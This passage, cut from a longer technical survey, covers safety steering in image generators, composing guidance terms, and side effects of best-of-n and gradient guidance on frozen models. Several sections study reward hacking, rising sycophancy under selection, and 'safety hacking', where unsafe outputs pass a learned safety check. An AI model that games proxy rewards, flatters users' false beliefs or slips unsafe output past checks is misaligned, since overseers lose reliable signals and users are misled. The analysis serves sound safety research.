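| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | 72.6 | 41.0 | 50.2 | 30.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 34.6 | 7.8 | 33.0 |
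| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | 68.8 | 22.0 | 40.4 | 22.8 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 | 67.6 | 31.0 | 43.8 | 33.4 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 13.2 | 30.2 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 18.2 | 24.0 |

Using only the matching category worked best in every column. The gap was largest for sexual prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, where combining all seven categories gave a harmful rate of 48.8%, compared with 3.2% for the matching category alone. On violent prompts, the full list cut the rate from 52.8% to 13.6%, so a developer who tested only those prompts would have concluded that the list worked.

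The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% under the hate category is the most striking result, but also one of the weakest. It is about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of images are treated as independent samples. It shrank to 0.2 points when Xiang and colleagues described hate with a more detailed set of words, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly. The evidence that a long list dilutes the protection is much stronger than the evidence that suppressing one harm encourages another.

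Xiang and colleagues attribute the dilution to safety directions that partly cancel each other. The directions they computed for each category diverged, and the relationships between them changed from step to step. They also measured how much of each category's direction remained in the combined one, using a ratio that simplifies to the cosine between the two. This ratio was notably low for the sexual direction on sexual prompts.

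Unlike in the vector example, the generator receives the full list as one text prompt, not as seven separate directions added together. Part of the loss may come from how the text encoder represents a long string of unrelated words. The choice of words also matters. Replacing the original 20 words with 42 more specific ones for the same seven categories lowered the harmful rate on sexual prompts from 48.8% to 25.8%.

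### Following one harm at a time

The remedy that Xiang and colleagues propose, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), never combines the categories. At each step of Safe Latent Diffusion, it works as follows:

1. The network computes a separate unsafe direction for each category, instead of one for the whole list, along with the prompt's own direction.
2. CASG picks the category whose direction has the highest cosine with the prompt's direction.
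3. Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from that category alone, with its other settings unchanged.

The choice can change at every step. In the SAFREE version, CASG instead picks the category that accounts for the largest part of the prompt's embedding.

On T2VSafetyBench, the source of the prompts above, CASG cut the harmful rate of Safe Latent Diffusion from 25.2% to 9.8%. On three other benchmarks, it cut the rate by 2.5 to 5.9 points. It cut SAFREE's harmful rate by 1.1 to 6.7 points. Image quality on 1,000 ordinary captions hardly changed for Safe Latent Diffusion, whose FID went from 52.1 to 52.0, but worsened for SAFREE, whose FID rose from 43.8 to 46.3.

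The size of the largest gain depends on the word list. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the words with synonyms, Safe Latent Diffusion had a rate of 14.8% on T2VSafetyBench without CASG and 10.6% with it. Changing the words produced about two thirds of the reduction that CASG produced with the original list, and it added no computation, while CASG's extra predictions increased the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds.

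Xiang and colleagues tested classifying the prompt only once, before generation starts. They had GPT-4o pick the category, then ran Safe Latent Diffusion with the matching words. On T2VSafetyBench this came close to CASG, at 12.3%. On another benchmark, Unsafe Diffusion, it gave 20.1%, worse than the full list's 15.7% and about twice CASG's 9.8%. They attribute this to ambiguous prompts and the fixed choice of category.

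Because CASG follows a single category at each step, it can neglect other harms when a prompt contains several. If an image is becoming both sexual and violent, and the sexual direction has a cosine of 0.50 with the prompt while the violent one has 0.49, CASG does not steer away from violence at that step. It may switch to the violent category after suppressing the sexual content, but by then the earlier steps have settled the layout. In the table, steering away from sexual content alone left 26.4% of the images from violent prompts harmful, about twice the rate with the full list, which suggests how much harm might remain when a category is neglected. Xiang and colleagues do not report separate results for prompts with several harms.

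The CASG paper also acknowledges that the method may change what a harmful prompt depicts, because the harmful intent can be tied to the main object. It describes this as acceptable when the request is malicious. The change is a bigger problem when the detector mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

### A bound on the error

Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, analyse separate gradients that the sampler really does add up. They bound the squared distance between the tilted distribution and the distribution that guidance produces. The distance they use, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. Up to constant factors, the bound is

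$$A \;+\; G(G-1)\,\mu^2 \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\phi_t\big]\,dt \;+\; C,$$

where $G$ is the number of terms, $\mu$ is the length of each gradient, and $\cos\phi_t$ is the average cosine over all pairs of terms at time $t$.

$A$ arises because a flow model links starting noise to finished outputs. Tilting makes some outputs more common, so these links should change, but the usual methods treat them as fixed. $C$ is the error from scoring a single predicted endpoint. It grows with the number of terms, the uncertainty about the endpoint and the curvature of the reward, and shrinks when the prediction already scores well.

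The middle part comes from misalignment and is zero when all gradients point the same way. It includes disagreements at any angle, whereas PCGrad adjusts gradients only when the angle between them is above 90 degrees. It grows quickly with the number of terms, since $G(G-1)$ is 2 for two terms and 30 for six.

The derivation of the middle part assumes that the correct push is as long as the sum of the individual gradients would be if they were all aligned, which is false in general. At the end of a run, the correct push is exactly the sum of the gradients, whatever the angle between them. The middle part also depends on how a developer writes the reward. Writing the same total reward as two opposing terms instead of one changes the bound, but not the sampler, its target, or the true error. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that conflict causes the error.

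Yu and colleagues' other explanation is more convincing. If two rewards each have two peaks but share only one, their sum can have a smaller peak between the two they don't share, where both gradients are far from zero but cancel. A sampler that follows the summed gradient can get stuck there, like the planner between the door and the table in the first section. That point satisfies neither reward, and the generator may never have produced anything like it.

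### Learning a correction

Their method, Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance, keeps the summed gradient where the terms agree and replaces it with a learned push where they don't:

$$g = (1-w)\,g_{\text{sum}} + w\,\nabla V(x_t, t).$$

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, increases with the conflict score $1-\cos\phi$, which is 1.8 for the two vectors above. $V$ is a small network that predicts the final total reward from the unfinished sample. To train $V$, Yu and colleagues keep the generator frozen, run it with guidance to the end many times, and score the results. They then fit $V$ to those scores, using only the points where the conflict exceeds a threshold.

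The gradient of $V$ can lead out of a trap because $V$ reflects where the run ends rather than how the terms change locally. However, each new combination of terms needs its own training, which took about 10 minutes for the mazes below and 20 for the faces and cubes.

The first test used a generator of points in the plane, which form three round clusters, and two classifiers as terms. The main measure, coverage, was the share of samples within two standard deviations of the centre of a correct cluster. When the required labels made the terms conflict, coverage was 71.7% with the plain sum, 75.2% with PCGrad and 93.8% with the learned correction. When both terms required the same label, coverage with the plain sum was 89% or 94%.

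A perfect sampler would have a coverage of about 86.5%, because that is the share of a two-dimensional Gaussian cluster that lies within two standard deviations of its centre. Plain guidance scored 71.7%, so it loses many samples. The corrected samples scored 93.8%, which suggests that they crowd too closely around the centre. Guidance Matching, a slower method that learns the entire push from correct examples, came closest to the ideal at 84.5%.

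Judging the samples by the classifiers alone would have understated the failure. The classifiers gave samples from the plain sum an average probability of 89.6% for the required labels, but more than a quarter of those samples lay outside the correct cluster's boundary.

Applying the correction where it isn't needed can also do damage. In this test, with the threshold at zero, the network trained on every point, and the average probability of the required labels fell to 68.4%.

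### Mazes and cubes

The remaining tests used generators that plan movements. In the mazes, a generator trained on collision-free paths had to meet new requirements, such as avoiding two extra obstacles or visiting two places. In the cube tasks, a robot arm had to pick up a cube or stack one on another while avoiding obstacles.

Yu and colleagues also tested GLASS-FKS, which generates several candidates in parallel and favours those that score well, so it doesn't rely on a summed gradient. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task.

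| Task and added terms | Plain sum | PCGrad | Learned correction | GLASS-FKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, two obstacles | 16 | 27 | 79 | 100 |
| Maze, two goals | 23 | 32 | 72 | 100 |
| Maze, two moving obstacles | 42 | 46 | 61 | 100 |
| Maze, one fixed and one moving obstacle | 12 | 18 | 36 | 100 |
| Picking up a cube, two obstacles | 58 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Picking up a cube, goals | 46 | 7 | 94 | 82 |
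| Stacking cubes, two obstacles | 12 | 0 | 72 | 32 |
| Stacking cubes, two obstacles and smoothness | 9 | 0 | 61 | 24 |

The stacking policy succeeded in 100% of test runs without steering or obstacles, but in only 12% with plain guidance and obstacles. Some of that drop could reflect the harder task. But the learned correction succeeded in 72% of runs with the same obstacles, so at least 60 points of the drop come from the way plain guidance steers. Plain guidance was also less safe, averaging 1.2 violations per run compared with 0.1 for the learned correction.

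PCGrad did worse on all four cube tasks than ignoring the conflict. Yu and colleagues argue that it suits training, where thousands of later updates can make up for a weak one, but not sampling, where each step happens once. The vector example suggests another reason. PCGrad strengthens the push when the terms disagree, and a stronger push can easily ruin the precise movements that stacking needs.

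Even a seemingly harmless objective like the smoothness term can cause conflict. It penalises the squared distance between neighbouring points of the trajectory, so it scores best when the arm doesn't move, which puts it in conflict with any term that requires movement.

In the mazes, the paper's safety rate is the share of paths that avoid the original walls. The generator had learned to avoid these walls from its training examples, but none of the added terms measured whether it still did, so the collisions are a side effect in the strict sense. Under plain guidance, only 34% to 41% of paths stayed clear of the walls. The learned correction raised this to between 43% and 74%, although it had no term for walls either.

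GLASS-FKS reached the goal in every maze run, which doesn't fit Yu and colleagues' claim that their method consistently outperforms the alternatives. But it took 533 milliseconds per path, compared with 168 for theirs, and violated the added constraints more often in three of the four settings. Adding the learned correction to MPPI, a classical planner that refines the generated path, gave the best overall results in the mazes. This combination succeeded in 92% to 98% of runs, compared with 41% to 69% for MPPI alone.

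Increasing the number of obstacles from two to six reduced success to 12% for the plain sum and 34% for the learned correction.

### Faces

Yu and colleagues also edited 1,000 photographs of faces with pairs of descriptions: sad and angry, sad and happy, or sad and curly-haired. They used CLIP for both terms and other networks to evaluate the results, including one that measured whether the face still looked like the same person.

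| Method | Match with first description | Match with second description | Same person | Difference from original (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.521 | 0.528 | 0.543 | 0.217 |
| PCGrad | 0.650 | 0.337 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| Learned correction | 0.592 | 0.602 | 0.681 | 0.226 |
| GLASS-FKS | 0.127 | 0.037 | 0.329 | 0.313 |

PCGrad sacrificed the second description to fulfill the first, often leaving out the anger. The learned correction matched both descriptions better than the plain sum did. It also preserved identity better, although no term measured identity. But its images differed slightly more from the originals overall. Here GLASS-FKS was the worst method by far, because few of its random candidates resembled the original photograph.

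The paper reports that the learned correction has the best visual quality score, 0.543, but its full results list 0.586 for GLASS-FKS. Yu and colleagues also found that CLIP's score changes erratically and produces artefacts that raise the score without improving the image. This makes $V$ hard to train, because a network that predicts this score will reproduce its flaws.

### Why exact guidance for each term does not add up

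Suppose a developer had perfect guidance for each term separately, with no approximation at all. Adding the two would still not give perfect guidance for both together. With two terms, the exact push is the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{w_1 r_1(x_0)}\,e^{w_2 r_2(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big],$$

the logarithm of an average product. Adding the separate pushes gives the gradient of

$$\log\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{w_1 r_1(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{w_2 r_2(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big]\Big),$$

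the logarithm of a product of averages. The two agree if the multipliers are independent given $x_t$, but generally not otherwise.

Take a noisy image with a 50% chance of becoming nude and a 50% chance of becoming violent. Each term gives −1 to the harm it detects and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 3. The correct value of this noisy image depends on how the two harms overlap:

| Overlap | Chance of a harmless image | Average product | Product of averages |
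|---|---|---|---|
| The nude images are the violent ones | 50% | 0.501 | 0.276 |
| Independent | 25% | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Every image has exactly one of the harms | 0% | 0.050 | 0.276 |

The first case is ten times as valuable as the last, so exact guidance would push strongly away from noisy images of the last kind. Summed guidance assigns all three cases the same value, so it doesn't push images from one kind toward another.

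Du and colleagues point out in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) that multiplying distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first and then multiplying. Summing the scores corresponds to the second procedure, but a diffusion sampler needs the first. The two agree when no noise is left, but by then the sampler has already determined the layout. Du and colleagues therefore take extra sampling steps at each noise level so that the sample can settle before the noise decreases, which requires more computation.

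This composition error can occur even when the terms don't conflict. If both terms were the same nudity detector, their gradients would point in the same direction, but for an image with a 50% chance of becoming nude, their sum would push 1.8 times as hard as exact guidance for a single detector with double the weight. A conflict score based on the angle between the gradients would miss this error.

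### Logical rules

Many requirements are logical combinations of properties, such as "red or yellow" or "neither nude nor violent". Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, worked out when guidance for such a combination can be computed exactly from guidance for its parts. Their method, LogDiff, uses the gradient for each property and the probability $\pi$ that the current noisy sample will end up with that property. A classifier trained on noisy samples or the diffusion model itself can estimate $\pi$.

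The rule for "not" shows why the probability matters. If $s$ is the gradient of $\log \pi$, the push away from the property is

$$\nabla \log(1-\pi) = -\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, s.$$

The usual shortcut is to subtract $s$ at a constant strength. A strength of 1 is 19 times too strong when the property has a 5% chance of appearing, and 19 times too weak when it has a 95% chance.

LogDiff handles "or" between mutually exclusive properties by averaging their gradients, weighted by each property's probability. If a shape has a 60% chance of turning out red and a 10% chance of yellow, red gets six sevenths of the weight, and the sample settles on red. A constant equal weighting keeps pulling the sample towards both, and in some of the experiments it produced orange.

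For "and", the rule is still the plain sum. It is exact only if the properties are independent given the noisy sample, so it does not fix the overlap problem in the table above. Alesiani and colleagues tested LogDiff on coloured digits and simple three-dimensional scenes, and used a separate classifier to check whether each image satisfied the formula.

| Formula | Digits, constant weights | Digits, LogDiff | Scenes, constant weights | Scenes, LogDiff |
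|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 80.4% | 80.4% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Not | 99.5% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Or, exclusive properties | 77.0% | 98.0% | 63.3% | 94.3% |
| Or, independent properties | 76.7% | 97.2% | 74.4% | 96.0% |
| Five operators combined | 75.2% | 94.4% | 57.9% | 87.6% |

LogDiff does much better than constant weights on "or" and on nested formulas, but no better on "and". Constant weights did slightly better on "not", because overly strong guidance does remove the property. But on photographs of faces, constant negation gave worse image quality, with an FID of 32.9, compared with 23.6 for LogDiff and 21.6 without guidance.

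LogDiff can also replace each wanted class A with "A and not B", where B is the most likely rival at that step. This raised the score for "and" to 83.6% on the digits and 86.4% on the scenes. If A and B exclude each other, "A and not B" means the same as A, so the replacement would not change exact guidance. The gain must therefore come from compensating for errors in the model.

The rule for "not" suggests an alternative to CASG's choice of a single harm in safety steering. Steering toward "neither sexual nor violent nor hateful" would give each harm its own coefficient $\pi/(1-\pi)$. With probabilities of 90%, 50% and 1%, the coefficients would be 9, 1 and 0.01, so the second harm would still affect the steering and the third would have almost no effect. Alesiani and colleagues tested digits, scenes, faces and drug molecules, but not harm categories. The approach would need a reliable probability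 for each harm in very noisy images, and errors would change the coefficient most when the harm is most likely. At a true probability of 90%, an estimate of 95% would raise the coefficient from 9 to 19.

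## Why aspects that no term mentions change

In the maze tests, steering made paths run into walls, though none of the added terms involved walls. Such a side effect can arise because the affected property is correlated with the score or competes with it for limited room, because the score is wrong about the outputs it ranks highest, or because the sampler leaves the region the generator has learned. Each cause produces different measurements, so a developer can often work out which one is responsible.

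### Correlation with the score

Take any attribute $f(x)$ of an output, such as its length or whether it mentions a certain group of people. Under the tilted distribution with a single term $r$ of weight $w$, its average is

$$m(w) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[f\,e^{wr}]}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{wr}]}.$$

Differentiating this fraction with respect to $w$ gives

$$\frac{dm}{dw} = \mathbb{E}_w[f r] - \mathbb{E}_w[f]\,\mathbb{E}_w[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_w(f, r),$$

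where the subscript $w$ means that the averages are over outputs steered at that weight. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states this identity for any attribute with a finite average. The attribute rises if outputs with more of it tend to score better, and falls if they tend to score worse. It makes no difference whether a term mentions it.

Suppose 10% of a model's texts mention a certain minority group. A toxicity classifier flags 40% of those texts and 5% of the rest, and steering multiplies the probability of every flagged text by $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. A text about the group then has an average multiplier of $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.135 = 0.654$, and any other text has $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.135 = 0.957$. After renormalising, the group's share is

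$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.654}{0.1 \times 0.654 + 0.9 \times 0.957} = 7.1\%.$$

Texts about the group have become 29% rarer, although no term in the objective mentions it. Raising the weight further has little effect because steering doesn't penalise the unflagged texts. Even with an infinite weight, texts about the group would still have a share of 6.6%.

The drop is the same whether the flags are right or wrong, so a developer can't tell from the drop alone whether the flags are right. If 40% of the texts about the group really are abusive, a perfect classifier would produce the same drop. If only 5% are, most of the flags are mistakes, and a better classifier would remove the side effect.

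Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the total change for any yes-or-no property with a base probability of $q$:

$$\text{change} = \frac{q(1-q)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{Z}.$$

$M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average multipliers of outputs with and without the property, and $Z$ is the average multiplier of all outputs. The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest at $q = 50\%$, so a small difference between $M_1$ and $M_0$ has the most effect when half of the unsteered outputs have the property. Best-of-n follows a similar rule based on ranks, changing the average of $f$ by $n$ times the covariance between $f$ and $u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is again the share of unsteered outputs with lower scores.

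A side effect can also reverse direction as the weight grows, because the result of strong steering depends on the few highest-scoring outputs. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies agree with a user's mistaken belief and the other half correct it. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing replies, 1% score 5 and the rest score 0. At a weight of 0.5, the share of agreeing replies falls from 50% to 46%, but at a weight of 1 it rises to 60%, so a trial at the lower weight would be misleading about the direction of the effect at the higher one.

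Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then ran best-of-n on a frozen, instruction-tuned model. As $n$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others. The score differences came from another model's replies, so the prediction carried over between models.

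The KL divergence limits how far correlation can move an attribute. The limit in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also depends on how often the unsteered model produces extreme values. If the attribute is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average can move by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If the attribute and the score are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, an exact tilt moves the average by $\rho$ times that maximum. For example, if reply length has a standard deviation of 50 words and a correlation of 0.2 with the score, an exact tilt with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats changes the average length by 10 words.

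### Attributes that compete for a limited resource

The covariance identity doesn't explain why an attribute correlates with the score. One common reason is that the two compete for a limited resource. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed "negative side effects" among the problems of AI safety. They used the term for the harm that results when designers leave features out of the objective that seem irrelevant but matter.

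*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this concern in a theorem. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a robot receives a proxy that counts only some of them. A constraint, such as a shared budget, prevents all the attributes from rising together indefinitely.

Their example is a recommendation system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which start at 2 each, while the other two start at 6.8 each. Utility is then 17.6. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises utility until it peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are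 at zero, where utility is only 14.1. The proxy measures revenue and engagement perfectly, so the whole loss comes from omitting diversity and well-being.

The theorem concerns a robot that optimises such a proxy without limit. Utility eventually falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy counts, if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
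- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains in the others.

The floor matters in this example because negative values would also use up the budget. The omitted attributes therefore stop at zero, which limits the loss.

Only part of this argument applies to a frozen generator. Its outputs do have limited resources, since a 100-word reply with more warnings has less room for information. But the robot in the theorem can move the world to any feasible state, whereas an exact tilt can only change the relative odds of outputs the generator already produces. If warnings crowd out information, the two are already negatively correlated in unsteered replies, and the covariance identity gives the size of the effect. If they are independent in unsteered replies, rewarding warnings doesn't change the average amount of information.

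A finite weight limits the change further. If the weighted score differs by at most $\Delta$ between the best and worst outputs, an exact tilt multiplies the odds of any property by a factor between $e^{-\Delta}$ and $e^{\Delta}$. In the minority-group example, $\Delta$ is 2, so no pattern of flags could have cut the group's share below 1.5%.

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. This multiplier is never more than $n$, so a very rare harm stays rare unless $n$ is large. But it is close to zero for low-ranked outputs, so common properties can almost disappear. For example, if 10% of the base model's texts mentioned the minority group and all of them scored below every other text, best-of-16 would return one only when all 16 candidates mentioned the group, which has a probability of $10^{-16}$.

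### Selecting the score's mistakes

Real scores also contain errors, and selection favours outputs whose scores are too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

The winner's curse doesn't by itself make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical output is real and half is error, whatever the value of $n$. The overestimate grows as $n$ increases, but so does the true reward. The true reward can decline only if errors dominate among the highest-scoring outputs.

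Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens for questions with a right answer. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the means matter most at small $n$ and the spreads at large $n$. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls towards zero if wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger spread. With means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

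$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose a reward model's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 for wrong answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, $n^*$ is about 7. If it is 1.2, $n^*$ is about 270,000, so the decline would probably never appear in practice. The formula is only a rough guide, especially for small $n$, but it suggests that similar reward models can have very different values of $n^*$.

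*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this rise and fall in experiments with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in robot control, selection increasingly favoured candidates with overly optimistic scores as the number of candidates grew. A better sampler wouldn't necessarily help. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for win rate (how often its output beats another), but notes that it is still open to reward hacking.

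Khalaf and colleagues studied how the average true reward changes as steering gets stronger. Their theorem covers best-of-n and related methods, and it states that the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. This leaves four regimes:

| Regime | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | True reward rises | True reward rises |
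| Reward hacking | True reward rises | True reward falls |
| Reward grokking | True reward falls | True reward rises |
| Immediate decline | True reward falls | True reward falls |

Despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem allows for cases where the proxy is good enough that the true reward never falls.

The theorem as printed is also too broad, because it covers every bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.11 at $n=1$, 0.13 at 2, 0.08 at 7, 0.70 at 256 and 0.37 at 1,000, so it has at least three turning points. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the strength of steering. The conclusion holds if the true reward, averaged at each proxy score, has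 at most one turning point as the proxy score rises. That is plausible for many proxies, but a developer has to check it.

The covariance identity also applies to the true reward, which is an unpenalised aspect like any other. For soft best-of-n with a fixed number of samples, Khalaf and colleagues show that the true reward reaches its turning point when its covariance with the proxy among the steered outputs reaches zero. A proxy that agrees with the true reward across ordinary outputs can disagree with it among the high-scoring outputs that steering makes common.

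The first experiment used 60,000 scored replies to a single prompt and a proxy with a known flaw. The proxy equaled the true reward except among the highest scores, where a higher proxy meant a lower true reward. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of replies, soft best-of-n with the best weight achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about $n = 50$. The experiment shows how much careful tuning can recover, but not how often the problem occurs, because the flaw was built in.

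A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts, with 12,600 replies to each from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward. Much smaller proxy models were trained on its labels, with noise in 25% of them in some runs. Tuning recovered the peak of the true reward when that reward rose and then fell, but when the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best setting was no steering. Since a model supplied the true reward, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed the decline.

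Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, but not access to the generator. The true scores could come from a judge that takes too much computation to run on every reply. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the $n$ or weight at which the true reward stops rising. If the true reward has several turning points, the method could settle on a lower peak or even a trough. The chosen setting also suits only the quality that the true scores measure, and humour or variety may start to decline at a much smaller $n$.

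A safety filter doesn't solve the problem either. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls it safety hacking when the system returns an unsafe output that passes a learned safety check. Suppose 1% of the outputs that pass are unsafe, and these always score highest for helpfulness because they fully answer a harmful request. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 passing outputs would then return an unsafe one 63% of the time.

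### Leaving the base distribution

Best-of-n always returns an output that the frozen generator produced by itself, but gradient guidance doesn't, so the limits on exact tilting and selection don't apply to it.

*Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) uses a geometrical result by Chung and colleagues to explain how guidance causes texture and colour artefacts. Suppose realistic images vary in only $k$ of the array's $D$ dimensions. Adding noise of strength $\sigma$ then puts almost every sample about $\sigma\sqrt{D-k}$ away from the clean images. With 196,608 pixel values and, say, 1,000 dimensions of realistic variation, this distance is $442\sigma$, and samples typically deviate from it by only $0.7\sigma$. The network has therefore trained almost entirely on samples from a thin shell. If guidance pushes a sample several $\sigma$ off this shell,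 the network's predictions become less reliable, and the errors accumulate over later steps to produce the artefacts.

The damage can be greatest late in the run, when little noise is left. According to *ManifoldGD* (2026), at that point even a small shift away from realistic images can sharply reduce a sample's likelihood. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) describes the same drift in planned movements and attributes it to inexact guidance.

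Pushes that look small can add up to a large KL divergence. In a sampler that adds fresh noise, each step draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $b$ in every dimension, and shifting its centre by a distance $\delta$ adds $\delta^2/(2b^2)$ nats to the divergence. Fifty steps with a push of $2b$ each could therefore produce a divergence of up to 100 nats, compared with at most 1.84 for best-of-16. In 196,608 dimensions, the fresh noise at each step has a length of about $443b$, so each push is less than half a percent as long as the noise. The finished images may diverge by less than 100 nats, but a limit that high is not a useful guarantee. A sampler without fresh noise doesn't have this limit.

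The omitted-attributes theorem fits this case better than it fits an exact tilt. The generator's predictions normally keep anatomy, grammar and texture realistic without any term for them, but not reliably in regions the generator never learned. There, gradient steps can degrade any of these properties to improve the score slightly, as in the garbled text that satisfied MuCoLa's terms.

### Telling the causes apart

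A developer can predict the side effects of an exact tilt by generating unsteered outputs, weighting each one by $e^{wr}$, and taking the weighted average of the attribute. Any difference between this prediction and the steered outputs, beyond sampling noise, comes from the sampler. For example, if the minority group's share had fallen from 10% to 4%, 2.9 points of the drop would come from correlation and 3.1 from the sampler. The prediction needs roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ unsteered outputs, which is about 150 at 5 nats but 22,000 at 10, so it is practical only for fairly mild steering.

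*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that an exact tilt preserves the relative odds of outputs with the same score, which provides another check on the sampler. The minority group makes up 6.6% of the unflagged texts and 47% of the flagged ones. An exact tilt changes neither figure, so a change in either would suggest that the sampler caused it. This check has to be done one prompt at a time, because steering can change which prompts contribute most of the outputs with a given score.

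| Cause | What can change | Does it occur with best-of-n? | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Attributes that correlate with the score in unsteered outputs | Yes | Reweighted unsteered outputs show the same change |
| Competition for a resource | Attributes that share length, space or time with the rewarded ones | Yes | The change shrinks when the limit is relaxed, for example by allowing longer replies |
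| Errors in the score | The true reward | Yes | An independent judge's ratings fall while the proxy rises |
| Off-manifold drift | Any attribute, even one that is independent of the score | No | Best-of-n outputs with similar scores don't show the change |

More than one row can apply, since competition is one source of correlation and drift can exploit errors in the score.

Lee and Lee suggest comparing the guided images with two sets of real photographs, such as a general collection and a collection of the intended bird species. Successful guidance makes FID worse against the general collection but better against the intended species, because the images have become more specialised. If FID gets worse against both, the images are deteriorating. This comparison is harder for a safety term, because the intended set would have to include every kind of harmless image that fits the prompt.

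## Measured side effects in text

Two 2021 studies examined how making a language model less toxic affects inoffensive text. Both found that most of the damage was to text by or about minority groups. The studies tested retraining as well as steering, so only part of their evidence concerns frozen models.

### Detoxification and minority dialects

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tests four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 Medium. Three leave the weights frozen: PPLM shifts the model's hidden states, GeDi edits the next-token probabilities, and filtering generates ten outputs and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier rates least toxic. The fourth trains the model further on non-toxic text. All four use the same labelled online comments to define toxicity.

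In the first test, Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to existing text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so when it doubles, each token is half as likely on average. They used non-toxic tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and 1,000 other non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

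PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets containing identity words. With GeDi, the gap between dialects grew as the steering weight increased. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and under strong steering this ratio reached about 400. GeDi's default weight of 30 gave almost infinite perplexities, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison.

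An exact tilt of ordinary strength could not cause changes this large. A 4.3-fold increase in perplexity makes a 20-token tweet nearly five trillion times less likely. An exact tilt using a toxicity score from 0 to 1 with a weight of 3 can make a text at most 20 times less likely, however long it is. PPLM and GeDi steer at every token, so a small bias in the classifier accumulates over a sentence. Part of the increase comes from the classifier being trained on comments but applied to tweets, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

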